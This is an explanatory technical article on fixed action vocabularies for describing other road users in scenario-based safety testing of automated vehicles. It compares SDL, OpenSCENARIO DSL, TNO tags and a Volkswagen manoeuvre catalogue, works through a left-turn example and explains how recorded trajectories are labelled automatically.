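# Fixed action vocabularies for describing road users in automated-vehicle safety tests

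## Why safety tests need a way to describe other road users

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. Those conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, make up its operational design domain (ODD). Before a company puts a vehicle with an ADS on public roads, it has to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe. One common way to gather the evidence is scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose traffic situations, set them up in a simulator or on a test track, and check what the vehicle does in each.

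The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle, and any other vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian or animal in the test is called a road user. The test writer has to specify what each road user does, either by giving its exact path and speed or by choosing from an action vocabulary. An action vocabulary is a fixed list of small actions (turn left, accelerate, decelerate, stop), with a definition for each action and rules for combining them, shared by everyone who writes, stores or judges tests.

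### The limits of counting miles

The simplest safety test, driving and counting the accidents, would take a great many miles because serious accidents are rare even among human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive.

They took the US figure for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and made the kindest possible assumption, that the automated fleet has no fatal accident at all during the test. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. A fleet that is only just as safe as human drivers could still get through n miles by luck. To rule that out with 95% confidence, n has to be so large that Rⁿ drops to 5%:

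n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R), where R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸

This comes to at least 275 million miles, or about 440 million km, which would take a hundred vehicles roughly 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred vehicles. Safer roads require even more driving because there are fewer accidents to compare against. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (Neis and Beyerer, 2024) cites 6.6 billion km as the distance needed to show that a system for German motorways is at least as safe as a human driver.

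By the end of June 2026, ten years after the RAND report, the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its *Safety Impact* page. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, though their figure is for a fleet with no deaths. The distance is more than enough to measure common kinds of crash. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. But Waymo still does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

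Developers can therefore learn quite a lot about safety from miles driven, but only after the vehicles are on the road. Waymo had already decided its vehicles were safe enough before they drove those miles without a human at the wheel. The total also combines many versions of the software, and the company clears each new version through a separate process before release. A developer deciding whether to release next month's software needs another kind of evidence.

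### What a chosen situation adds

Scenario tests skip the uneventful miles that make up most driving. Neis and Beyerer illustrate the benefit with the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The car's system did not detect a truck trailer crossing its path, neither driver was paying enough attention, and the car's method of checking on its driver was inadequate. A test fleet might drive for a very long time before those factors coincide again, but an engineer can quickly put a crossing trailer into a simulation. Neis and Beyerer say that even a limited catalogue of scenarios helps, because removing any one factor makes the fatal combination less likely.

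*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average rate of events such as fatal accidents that a system brings to society. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk. A vehicle can pass every test in a catalogue and still have an unknown accident rate, because the catalogue does not show how often each situation occurs or which situations are missing. The paper reviews the known methods for reducing road testing, using an automatic emergency brake as its worked example, and finds none that could fully replace it, so scenario tests are best seen as a complement to road driving.

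The complement's usefulness depends on which scenarios go into the catalogue, and Neis and Beyerer call the number and character of those scenarios an open question. DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022), a French transport ministry report, gives two reasons for using scenarios, which call for somewhat different catalogues. One is to cover the space of possible situations, including extremely rare ones to which nobody can assign a probability. The other is to weight scenarios by how likely they are and so work towards an overall level of safety. For either purpose, testers need an agreed way to write situations down so that they can tell whether two situations are the same.

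### Scenes, scenarios and a left turn

The usual definitions of "scene" and "scenario" come from a paper by Ulbrich and colleagues, which *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) quotes and builds on. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everything on it at one moment. A scenario is the development from scene to scene over a span of time. A test case is a scenario with criteria for passing and failing, according to the ISO definition used in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

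Suppose the ego vehicle is on the main road at a T-junction, in a country that drives on the right. It needs to turn left into the side road, across the path of oncoming traffic, and no signal stops that traffic. An oncoming car is 50 m from the point where the two paths cross, travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), when it begins to brake gently, at 1.3 m/s² for 4 s.

After braking for 4 s, the oncoming car has slowed to 14 − 1.3 × 4 = 8.8 m/s and has covered 14 × 4 − ½ × 1.3 × 4² = 45.6 m, so it is 4.4 m short of the crossing point. If it then holds its speed, it gets there 4.5 s after it started to brake. Without braking, it would have arrived after 3.6 s. The ego vehicle has to decide whether to go first or wait, and the decision may well depend on the extra 0.9 s.

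Engineers describe traffic situations at several levels of detail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, because the steps of a car's development put contradictory demands on a scenario. The experts who look for hazards at the start need plain language, while a simulator needs exact numbers in a machine-readable file.

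- A functional scenario is a description in words: the ego vehicle turns left at a T-junction while an oncoming car approaches and brakes gently.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values, sometimes with a probability distribution over each range. The oncoming car might start 30 to 80 m away, at 8 to 17 m/s, and brake at 0.5 to 3 m/s².
- A concrete scenario has one exact value for each quantity: 50 m, 14 m/s, 1.3 m/s² and 4 s.

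The ranges are continuous, so a single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, and the tester has to choose a sample. Experts also differ in how much detail they put into a description, so Menzel and colleagues called for a unified vocabulary at the functional level, with distinct terms such as "vehicle A overtakes vehicle B".

These three levels are still in general use, with some revisions. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, place a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical. An abstract scenario is a formal statement of conditions, for instance that the oncoming car starts braking before the ego vehicle enters the junction, without specifying the exact motions that satisfy them. The term dates from 2021, and OpenSCENARIO DSL, a 2022 industry standard language for scenarios, adopted it.

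Neurohr and colleagues also found that people had been using "concrete scenario" to mean both the full record of how everything moved, which exists only after the test has run, and the specification before the run. The specification gives a starting scene, from which the motion follows once the engineers have fixed a model of behaviour for everyone involved. The left turn above is a specification. It fixes what the oncoming car does and leaves the ego vehicle's motion open, since engineers run the test to find out how the ego vehicle moves.

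### Where road users fit in the description of a scene

A full scenario contains much more than moving cars. Many researchers organize its parts with the six-layer model, which the German research project PEGASUS developed for motorways. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) refined the model and extended it to towns in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They compare it to a board game in which the first three layers are the board, the fourth contains the pieces and their moves, and the last two influence both the board and the pieces.

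| Layer | Contents | In the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic lights as fixed objects | The T-junction and its lanes |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails | Anything that blocks the view of the oncoming car |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, loose objects | The oncoming car and its braking |
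| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy road | Left open |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, messages between vehicles | No signal phase that protects the turn |

Layer 4 is the layer that matters for an action vocabulary. It includes things that could move but are currently still, such as parked cars. A standing tree belongs to layer 2 and a tree lying on the road to layer 3, but a falling tree belongs to layer 4 because it has a trajectory.

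Scholtes and colleagues restrict the model to what an observer could physically see and leave out goals and values, so a vocabulary that follows this rule describes what road users do but not why. In the left turn, the oncoming driver may be slowing down to let the ego vehicle through or to turn right into the same side road. The two cases can look identical for several seconds, and during that time layer 4 has the same entry for both.

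Scholtes and colleagues allow the movements in layer 4 to be described as either "trajectories or maneuvers". An action vocabulary becomes relevant in choosing between the two.

### Trajectories and actions

A trajectory is a road user's recorded or simulated position and speed over time. According to Neis and Beyerer, most published work on scenario-based simulation uses trajectories. Anyone who can track a vehicle's coordinates can produce one, and it is as accurate as the measurement, down to small changes in speed and the car's drift within its lane. This makes trajectories the best way to replay exactly what happened.

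A recorded trajectory is less useful for other purposes. Its coordinates tie it to the original road, so an engineer can change the weather or the buildings but cannot easily change the road's shape. Changing the motion is also awkward, because the new version has to remain consistent both internally and with the surroundings. Trajectories can also vary endlessly. An oncoming car that brakes at 1.31 m/s² follows a different trajectory from one that brakes at 1.30 m/s², so it makes little sense to ask what share of all possible trajectories a test set contains.

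The alternative is to describe the same motion as a sequence of actions, which Neis and Beyerer call manoeuvres. The oncoming car's part in the left turn becomes "decelerate", then "keep speed". Each action can have parameters, which are continuous quantities, here the braking rate of 1.3 m/s² and the duration of 4 s. It can also have a trigger, which is the condition that starts or ends it, here the car's distance of 50 m from the crossing point. The actions come from a fixed list, so the possible sequences of a given length can be counted. Four actions (accelerate, decelerate, keep speed, stop) give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of three, and a fair number of those, such as stopping three times in a row, are meaningless and can be removed.

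People who favour a fixed vocabulary hope for three things from it:

- **Countable coverage.** Testers could list the possible actions and combinations and report how many of them a test set contains.
- **Reuse.** A sequence taken from one road could run on another, or in an altered order, without anyone drawing new trajectories by hand.
- **Comparison between organisations.** If a manufacturer, a test laboratory and a regulator use the same list, each can read the others' tests.

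Steimle and colleagues found that people in the field often misunderstand one another because they lack agreed terms, which wastes time and money. For example, the software-testing standard IEEE 829 gives the word "scenario" three meanings, none of which is the one vehicle testers use.

A generalised description loses detail. Neis and Beyerer mention speed profiles and a vehicle's position within its lane as details it struggles to keep. In the left-turn example, suppose the oncoming driver slows by the same 5.2 m/s over the same 4 s, but brakes unevenly, as real drivers do. The car reaches the crossing point after 5.1 s if all the braking falls in the first two seconds, but after 3.9 s if it all falls in the last two. A label of "decelerate" with an average of 1.3 m/s² over 4 s fits both cases, yet the ego vehicle might turn safely in the first and hit the oncoming car in the second.

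## Choosing the set of actions

*The highD Dataset* (2018) presents vehicle tracks recorded by drone over German motorways. The researchers knew of no established list of motorway manoeuvres, so they wrote their own to label the tracks. It has four entries: free driving, following another vehicle, changing lane, and a "critical manoeuvre" for getting too close to the vehicle in front. Several lists are now available, and they differ a good deal, partly because they were designed for different purposes.

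WMG, a research department of the University of Warwick, wrote version 8.1 of its *Scenario Description Language (SDL)* for scenarios that people can read and simulators can run. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, needed to find similar situations in a large collection, so *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) describes road users with tags. *Classification of Driving Maneuvers in Urban Traffic for Parametrization of Test Scenarios*, by Hartjen, Philipp and colleagues at Volkswagen, catalogues urban manoeuvres to pick out of test-drive recordings. OpenSCENARIO DSL, the industry language for scenarios, has to give a simulator instructions. Version 2.2.0 of the language, published by the standards body ASAM (2026), is dated 19 March 2026, and ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* sets out what a vehicle can do.

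| Vocabulary | Speed | Steering and the road | Relation to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL 8.1 | Drive, reverse, stop, stopped | Lane change left or right, turn left or right | Cut-in, cut-out, towards, away, cross; collide |
| Tags of de Gelder and Op den Camp | Driving forward (subdivided by acceleration), reversing, standing still | Going straight, changing lane, turning, swerving | Same direction as ego, oncoming or crossing; position; lead vehicle or not |
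| Catalogue of Hartjen and colleagues | Accelerate, driveaway, keep velocity, standstill, decelerate, halt, reversing | Follow lane, lane change left or right, approach junction, cross junction, turn left or right, U-turn, approach crosswalk, cross crosswalk, park | Follow object, approach object, fall behind, passing |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.2.0 by ASAM (main entries) | `change_speed`, `keep_speed`, `change_acceleration`, `keep_acceleration`, `remain_stationary` | `drive`, `follow_lane`, `change_lane`, `follow_path` | `change_` and `keep_` versions of time gap, space gap, time headway and space headway |

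OpenSCENARIO DSL is the most open of these lists. Users can add their own actions because, according to ASAM's *8.1 Domain model introduction* (2026), no committee can predict them all. It also has a `replay_trajectory` action, which reproduces any recorded motion point by point. Since this action fits anything a road user could do, a reader can't tell from its label what the motion is.

### How fine to make the actions

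An action is worth splitting in two if the ego vehicle might have to respond differently to each part. For example, a car that gets round an obstacle by shifting sideways within its lane leaves the next lane free, while a car that moves into the next lane does not. The newest fine-grained list, from *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026), has separate labels for these, "nudge" and "lane borrowing". Bao, Zhao and Li sorted 190.8 hours of video into 16 steering actions and 6 speed actions, whereas the eight earlier data sets in their comparison have between two and eight steering actions. The new labels describe the ego vehicle, but the same distinctions apply to any car.

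Bao and colleagues also use three names for moving into another lane. A "lane change" is a move into a neighbouring lane that continues, a "merge" is a move out of a lane that ends or onto another road, and a "branch" is a move into a lane that splits off, such as a motorway exit. The steering may be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the lane layout. Where the researchers had only the vehicle's position and heading, they left lane-level actions unlabelled.

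A list can also divide speed more finely. *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)* (2025) presents a method that labels driving as accelerate, maintain speed or decelerate, then splits each label into slow, medium and fast according to the vehicle's speed. This could help separate early from late braking by the oncoming car in the left turn. If the boundary between medium and slow is 11 m/s, the car drops below it after 1.2 s when it brakes in the first two seconds, and after 3.2 s when it brakes in the last two.

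In both cases, though, the braking below 11 m/s lasts only about 0.8 s, and TAP requires every action to last at least one second. When the pieces are too short, the method gives the whole manoeuvre a single label based on its average, which loses the extra detail.

### Steering and speed

A car can brake while it turns, so a single list of actions needs an entry for every combination, such as "turn left while braking". Otherwise, annotators can record only one of the two actions.

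The usual solution is to keep two lists, one for longitudinal actions (along the direction of travel) and one for lateral actions (sideways). In *Defining Fundamental Vehicle Actions for the Development of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Zandén and Törngren (2020) start from the fact that a vehicle can only move in these two directions. They define a set of fundamental actions for each direction on motorways, derive all the physically possible combinations, and then analyse the combinations as sequences. Two lists also need far fewer names. Bao and colleagues use 16 lateral and 6 longitudinal labels, 22 in total. A single list with the same detail would have 81 entries. Each of the 16 lateral labels would be paired with each of the 5 longitudinal labels for a moving car (80 entries), and a stationary car, which needs no lateral label, would add one more.

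De Gelder and Op den Camp make the same split and measure sideways movement relative to the lane. A car that follows a long bend while staying in its lane is therefore "going straight". This keeps the shape of the road out of the description of the driver's actions.

SDL, by contrast, has no "accelerate" or "decelerate" manoeuvre. It labels a car "drive" whether the car speeds up, slows down or holds its speed, and records the difference in the numbers for target speed and acceleration. The more conversational of SDL's two levels adds words such as "decelerating", but the more exact level has only the numbers. Counting manoeuvre labels at the more exact level therefore cannot distinguish a test set full of braking cars from one in which no car brakes, unless the cars brake to a full stop.

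### Whether labels may overlap

Gyllenhammar and colleagues designed their actions to be collectively exhaustive and mutually exclusive, meaning that some label always applies and no two labels of the same kind apply at once. This simplifies the statistics because the shares of driving time for the different speed actions add up to 100%, and no vehicle is left out of the count for lack of a label.

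De Gelder and Op den Camp let their scenario categories overlap because they use them to find scenarios. A scenario in which the traffic light goes from green to amber gets both tags. This does no harm in a search, though it would distort a total. Most of the labels in *The highD Dataset* can also overlap, but a vehicle cannot be labelled as both driving freely and following another.

The catalogue of Hartjen and colleagues is somewhere in between. It has three layers, made up of rows, for the vehicle's own speed, the road and other traffic. A vehicle always has exactly one speed manoeuvre and at most one manoeuvre from each of the other rows. It can follow its lane, cross a junction and fall behind another car at once, but it cannot both cross the junction and turn left at it. The catalogue's 22 labels, counting left and right separately, would give about four million combinations if they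 could combine freely. The rules cut that to 8,064 at most, and many of those are impossible for other reasons.

A set of mutually exclusive actions can still fail to cover every case. In the layer for other traffic, for example, a car that is slower than the one in front is "falling behind" only if it is also decelerating. If it holds its lower speed, no label fits, even though the gap is growing.

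Putting the definitions in order can also prevent overlap. In the annotation instructions of *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the annotator assigns the first speed label whose trigger matches, and the most specific steering label. This works, but it makes the order part of the definition, so swapping two rules can change the label a recording gets. The speed labels in that scheme also depend on reasons, such as giving way to another road user or keeping a gap to the car ahead. The oncoming driver in the left turn would be hard to label because they may be letting the ego vehicle through or may be about to turn off.

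### Why "turn right" is not enough

"Turn right" describes one road user's movement without reference to any other. WMG calls this an absolute manoeuvre, and SDL uses four situations at a crossroads to show what it leaves out. In all four, a car V1 turns right near a car V2, and traffic keeps left, as in Britain.

| V1's heading relative to V2, before and after | Relation to V2's lane | What V2 has to deal with |
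|---|---|---|
| 270°, then 180° | Cut-in, then cut-out | V1 comes out of a side road, crosses V2's lane and drives off the opposite way |
| 90°, then 0° | Cut-in | V1 comes out of a side road and joins V2's lane |
| 180°, then 90° | Cut-in, then cut-out | V1 is oncoming and crosses V2's lane into a side road |
| 0°, then 270° | Cut-out | V1 was going the same way and leaves V2's lane |

V2 may have to brake hard in the first three cases and can probably carry on in the fourth. To distinguish these cases, SDL adds a relative manoeuvre, which describes how one road user moves with respect to another. The five relative manoeuvres are cut-in, cut-out, towards, away and cross. Combining each of them with the six absolute manoeuvres (drive, reverse, two lane changes and two turns) gives 30 identifiers, such as `TurnRight_Cross`. "Collide", "stop" and "stopped" are used on their own and bring the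 total to 33.

SDL describes the rest with two compasses. The heading compass gives the angle between the directions in which two vehicles point, which is 0° for the same direction, 180° for opposite directions, and 90° or 270° for a right angle. SDL also needs "towards" and "away" because the angle alone doesn't show whether a car at right angles is approaching or moving away. The position compass divides the space around a vehicle into eight sectors, running clockwise from front (F) and front side right (FSR) to front side left (FSL). For example, a car that cuts in from the right-hand lane may start from ahead (FSR) or from behind (RSR), and the two cases can have the same manoeuvre and heading.

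This precision makes the vocabulary much larger. Thirty combined manoeuvres, eight positions and the four main headings give 960 descriptions of a single moment, not counting differences in speed. Many of these are impossible or very rare, but someone has to review them to find out which.

The safety implications of "left" and "right" also depend on the country. In one of de Gelder and Op den Camp's worked examples, an oncoming vehicle turns right at a junction with traffic lights and crosses the ego vehicle's path. They say they assume right-hand traffic, but an oncoming vehicle that turns right crosses that path only where traffic keeps left, as it does in Singapore, where the paper's examples come from. The stated assumption looks like a mistake, and these labels make such mistakes easy. For lane changes and gaps, OpenSCENARIO DSL offers "inside" and "outside" as alternatives to left and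 right, and the map's driving rule determines which side is meant.

### Where an action starts and ends

ASAM's *6.2 Key terminology* defines an action as a "fundamental, non-decomposable behavior of an actor". This is a rule for using the list of actions, since a lane change can be physically divided into steering out and steering back. The rule makes it more important to define where each action starts and ends, because there are no smaller parts to refer to.

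The lane change shows how far definitions can diverge:

- In *The highD Dataset*, the vehicle crosses the lane markings and stays in the new lane.
- In SDL, the manoeuvre ends when the vehicle is in the centre of the new lane.
- In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the vehicle must also be aligned with the lane in heading and velocity, according to ASAM.
- Bao and colleagues use the period from 1.5 s before the vehicle crosses into the new lane to 1 s after.

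Bao and colleagues chose a short core period because the boundaries of the same kind of action differed by up to several seconds across their seven source data sets. Two laboratories could therefore agree that a car changed lane but report quite different durations for the lane change.

De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020) use a more physical criterion in *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*. They define a "mode" as a period in which a system shows no sudden change in its inputs, its parameters or the equations that describe it. Events mark the points where behaviour changes. For the oncoming car in the left turn, one event occurs when the driver starts to brake and another when the braking stops. This criterion suits abrupt changes better than gradual ones, because when a driver eases off the brake over two seconds, it is not obvious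 where one mode ends and the next begins.

It is also unclear whether holding a steady state counts as an action. Hartjen and colleagues found that an earlier definition, which required a transfer to a new state, left out lane following and car following. They therefore define a manoeuvre as an intentional transfer from one state to the next, "which can also be identical", and they label "keep velocity" as a manoeuvre. OpenSCENARIO DSL instead pairs actions that change a state with actions that keep it. `change_speed` ends when the vehicle reaches its target speed, while `keep_speed` continues until something else ends that phase of the scenario.

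In SDL, each manoeuvre has an active component, a terminating condition and a holding component, so holding a state is the last part of the previous manoeuvre. For "turn left", the car steers in an arc into the road on its left until it is in the centre of the target lane, then continues at its target speed. SDL groups the manoeuvres of several road users into numbered phases that start at the same moment for everyone, and the holding component defines what a car that finishes early does until the others are ready.

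Even so, SDL's rules for when "drive" ends are not quite consistent. According to its table of definitions, "drive" ends when the car reaches its target speed, unless the writer has attached a "while" condition. But under its execution logic, the car holds that speed until it reaches a target position, and the phase ends there. A careful writer would therefore add the "while" condition every time.

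### One left turn in three vocabularies

The oncoming car in the left turn starts 50 m from the crossing point, slows from 14 m/s to 8.8 m/s in 4 s and then holds its speed.

In the catalogue of Hartjen and colleagues, the car decelerates and then keeps its velocity in one layer, while in another it follows its lane, approaches the junction and crosses it. Actions in the two layers can change at different times. If the junction begins 6 m before the crossing point on the map, the car enters it after 3.8 s, while still braking, so "decelerate" and "cross junction" apply together for 0.2 s. The layer for other traffic stays empty for most of this time because it covers vehicles in front and in neighbouring lanes. If the ego vehicle waits, the oncoming car might count as "passing" it, but the definition doesn't specify whether a neighbouring lane can run in the opposite direction.

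The same motion in SDL, leaving out the lines that place the cars on the road, might look like this:

```
WHEN: [EGO] is [Going_Ahead]
  DO: [V1]
    PHASE 1: [Drive_Towards] [-, 8.8, -1.3] [EGO: RS, FSL]
    PHASE 2: [Drive_Cross] [TJ1, 8.8, 0] [EGO: RS, F]
      WHILE: [t1] [<] [2]
```

The first bracket after each manoeuvre contains the junction (if the car is in one), the target speed and the acceleration. The second contains V1's speed and position relative to the ego vehicle. RS stands for a range of relative speeds, which a writer could fill in only by assuming a speed for the ego vehicle. The duration of 4 s is not written out because it follows from the two speeds and the braking rate. The "while" line makes the second phase last 2 s. Without it, the phase could end immediately, because the car is already at its target speed.

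OpenSCENARIO DSL needs two actions and a route:

```
do serial:
    oncoming.change_speed(8.8mps, rate_profile: constant, duration: 4s) with:
        along(main_road)
    oncoming.keep_speed() with:
        along(main_road)
```

Here the writer gives the duration, which determines the braking rate. `change_speed` stays within the car's physical limits, so on a test track the result may differ slightly from the target. A separate action, `assign_speed`, sets the speed as soon as possible and may exceed those limits.

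The encodings differ most in how they react when something in the situation changes.

| Change to the situation | Hartjen and colleagues | SDL | OpenSCENARIO DSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oncoming car does not brake | "Decelerate" becomes "keep velocity" | Same manoeuvres, other numbers | `change_speed` disappears |
| The oncoming car turns right into the side road | "Cross junction" becomes "turn right" | "Drive" becomes "turn right" | Same actions, other route |
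| The ego vehicle waits instead of going first | No change, or "passing" | "Cross" becomes "away" | No change |

None of the OpenSCENARIO DSL actions in the comparison is a turn, because a car turns by following its route. Counting actions would therefore not distinguish an oncoming car that goes straight from one that turns off, although the first conflicts with the ego vehicle and the second may not. Counting turns requires looking at the routes as well.

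The ego vehicle's decision is a problem for SDL in particular. If the ego vehicle waits, V1 drives past and away without crossing its path. A writer who puts `Drive_Cross` in the second phase has thus assumed what the ego vehicle will do, which is what the test is supposed to find out. WMG answers that SDL doesn't control the ego vehicle, and that the relative positions can express its expected behaviour. Testers can then compare the run with the description to see whether the intended scenario took place. That is useful, but it means a relative label for the oncoming car is partly a prediction about the ego vehicle.

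Leaving out the ego vehicle also has a drawback, because the actions then don't show that two paths are about to cross. The two OpenSCENARIO actions would be the same for a car slowing down on an empty road. OpenSCENARIO DSL does have actions that set a gap or headway to another vehicle, so a writer can include that relation where it matters. Hartjen and colleagues use a parameter that starts the oncoming car's manoeuvre when the ego vehicle is a given distance from the junction. This seems better for tests of an ADS, because the label describes what the road user does, the trigger ties that action to the ego vehicle, and neither requires a guess about how the encounter ends.

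### Coarse and fine labels in one list

SDL has two levels of detail for readers ranging from test engineers to the public. The first corresponds to functional scenarios, where a speed can be "high", and the second to logical scenarios, where it can be a range such as 5 to 10 m/s.

De Gelder and Op den Camp arrange their tags in trees. "Driving forward", for example, has finer tags for acceleration below it. A developer testing an emergency brake can search for vehicles that slow down, while someone who needs a wide variety of situations can search for "driving forward" and get every vehicle tagged anywhere on that branch. A description can also use a general tag when the detail doesn't matter. Their example of a cut-in at merging lanes uses "changing lane" without a direction, so it covers lane changes to either side. Hartjen and colleagues do the same on a small scale by treating "halt"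 as a special case of "decelerate", so a search for decelerating cars should also return halting ones.

A tree is also useful when the evidence is poor. Bao and colleagues group their steering actions into families for turns, lanes, obstacles and the kerb. They score each family by adding up the probabilities that a video model assigns to the actions in it. A model that cannot distinguish a nudge from lane borrowing may still detect that the car is going round an obstacle.

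Because the labels are nested, a computer can turn "halt" into "decelerate" from the label alone, but someone has to return to the recording to turn "decelerate" into "halt". This is a reason to store fine labels wherever the data allow it. A tree also fixes the order in which actions are classified. If the kind of movement comes first and the direction second, a tester who wants every movement to the left has to collect them from several branches.

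Users still largely decide how deep the tree should go. ISO 34504, an international standard for categorising scenarios, has since adopted tags. In TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), de Gelder notes that the standard gives examples of tags and their application rather than instructions.

Each extra level needs more evidence to assign the label and leaves fewer recordings under it. Of the 86,624 video segments that Bao and colleagues collected in 26 countries, 45,060 show a car keeping to a straight lane, while only 46 show a merge to the right and 10 a nudge to the right. Seven of the 16 steering actions had fewer than 20 examples in the test portion, too few for a stable accuracy score, so the researchers reported the number the model got right, with its uncertainty. Ten nudges show that the action exists but are far too few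 to show how far cars usually move over, how quickly, or how long they stay there. A tester needs those figures to choose realistic parameters. For now, the tester would have to take them from nudges to the left or from the whole obstacle family, and assume that drivers behave much the same on both sides.

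## Labelling recorded traffic with actions

Bao and colleagues labelled much of their video with rules that a computer applied to the car's speed, heading and map position. Any large collection of recordings needs similar automatic labelling, because nobody has time to watch it all. The rules include thresholds, such as how hard a car has to brake before it counts as decelerating. These thresholds affect how many braking cars a tester finds when searching the collection.

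### From positions to labels

A typical recording gives each road user's position about ten times per second. A computer works out speed from changes in position, then acceleration from changes in speed, and both steps magnify measurement errors. If a single position is wrong by 1 cm, the acceleration calculated at that moment is wrong by 2 × 0.01 / 0.1² = 2 m/s². The oncoming car in the left turn brakes at 1.3 m/s², so this error would be larger than its actual braking.

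The first step is therefore to smooth the data. Bao and colleagues fit a parabola to the positions in each 0.7 s window. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024), which labels driving videos, uses a moving median of the speed over 20 samples. In *From Real-World Traffic Data to Relevant Critical Scenarios*, Lüttner, Neis and colleagues (2025) filtered out frequencies above 1.3 cycles per second, where measurement errors from sources such as the gaps in dashed lane markings outweigh the driver's own movements. A filter strong enough to remove the errors may also remove a brief tap on the brakes.

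The next step, map matching, identifies which lane the car was in at each moment. Where Bao and colleagues had a detailed map, they calculated a penalty for the possible sequences of lanes and chose the sequence with the lowest total. Each moment adds (d/h)² + 2Δθ², where d is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, h is half the lane's width and Δθ is the difference between the car's heading and the lane's. Staying in a lane adds nothing, moving to a neighbouring lane adds 2.0, and jumping to an unrelated lane adds 6.0.

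Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and a measurement error puts the car 2.0 m from the centre of its own lane and 1.5 m from the centre of the next. Each recorded position then adds a penalty of 1.31 if the car is assigned to its own lane, or 0.73 if it is assigned to the next. Switching over and back adds 4.0, so at ten positions per second the error has to last more than 0.7 s before a lane change gives the lower total penalty.

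The computer can then compare the values with thresholds. Bao and colleagues label a segment "decelerating" if the car is at least 10 km/h slower at the end than at the start, while *Data Limitations* uses a braking rate of 0.4 m/s². Either rule can label a car as slowing when the other does not. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.2 s loses only 8.6 km/h, so it is "cruising" under the first rule and braking under the second. A car that loses 12 km/h over ten seconds is "decelerating" under the first rule, but its rate, 0.33 m/s², is too low for the second.

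Labels flicker when a value hovers near a threshold, so the last step is to apply a minimum duration and join labels separated by short gaps. Bao and colleagues label a bend separately from a straight lane only if it lasts at least 2 s. They also join two stretches of the same steering action if the unlabelled gap between them is at most 0.7 s, so a turn whose labels drop out for half a second counts as one turn.

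### Thresholds learned from data

In *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)*, Harder and Behl wanted to take the thresholds from the data instead of choosing them by hand. They used 25,889 nine-second vehicle trajectories from 492 scenarios in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. TAP needs only a vehicle's speed, acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast its heading changes. It doesn't use a map, so it can also label a car following a bend as turning.

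The labels come in four levels, and each level refines the one before:

| Level | Steering labels | Speed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Left turn, right turn, straight | Accelerate, decelerate, maintain speed |
| Trend | Unchanged | Adds "stopped", for speeds below 0.1 m/s |
| Manoeuvre | Adds left merge and right merge | Unchanged |
| Action | Splits turns into gradual, medium and aggressive | Splits the moving labels into slow, medium and fast |

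TAP smooths out stray labels at the trend level. A "merge" is a turn one way followed by a turn the other way that starts within 4 s of the first one ending, so the label includes ordinary lane changes. Merges made up only 0.8% of the data set, and Harder and Behl chose the 4 s limit by inspecting these merges.

They set the threshold for "stopped" by hand too. To find the others, they averaged each quantity over one-second intervals and looked for cuts that divide the averages into equally varied groups. For each group, μ is the average difference between two of its members. The method then minimises

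J = Σ (μ₁ − μ₂)², summed over all pairs of groups.

Harder and Behl aim to make samples with the same label more similar to each other than to samples with different labels, but their formula doesn't do this because it doesn't measure the distance between groups. If speeds were spread evenly from 0 to 30 m/s, the formula would cut them at 10 and 20 m/s, although a car at 9.9 m/s drives much like one at 10.1 m/s. If the speeds formed one tight cluster and one loose one, a cut between the clusters would score badly because one group would vary more than the other. The thresholds divide the data consistently, but they don't show where one kind of driving ends and another begins.

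The optimisation produced these values:

- **Yaw rate:** 0.0283, 0.0754 and 0.1541 rad/s, or about 1.6, 4.3 and 8.8 degrees per second, for the lower limits of gradual, medium and aggressive turns.
- **Acceleration:** below −1.37 m/s² for "decelerate" and above +1.56 m/s² for "accelerate".
- **Speed:** 10.2 m/s between slow and medium, and 24.4 m/s between medium and fast.

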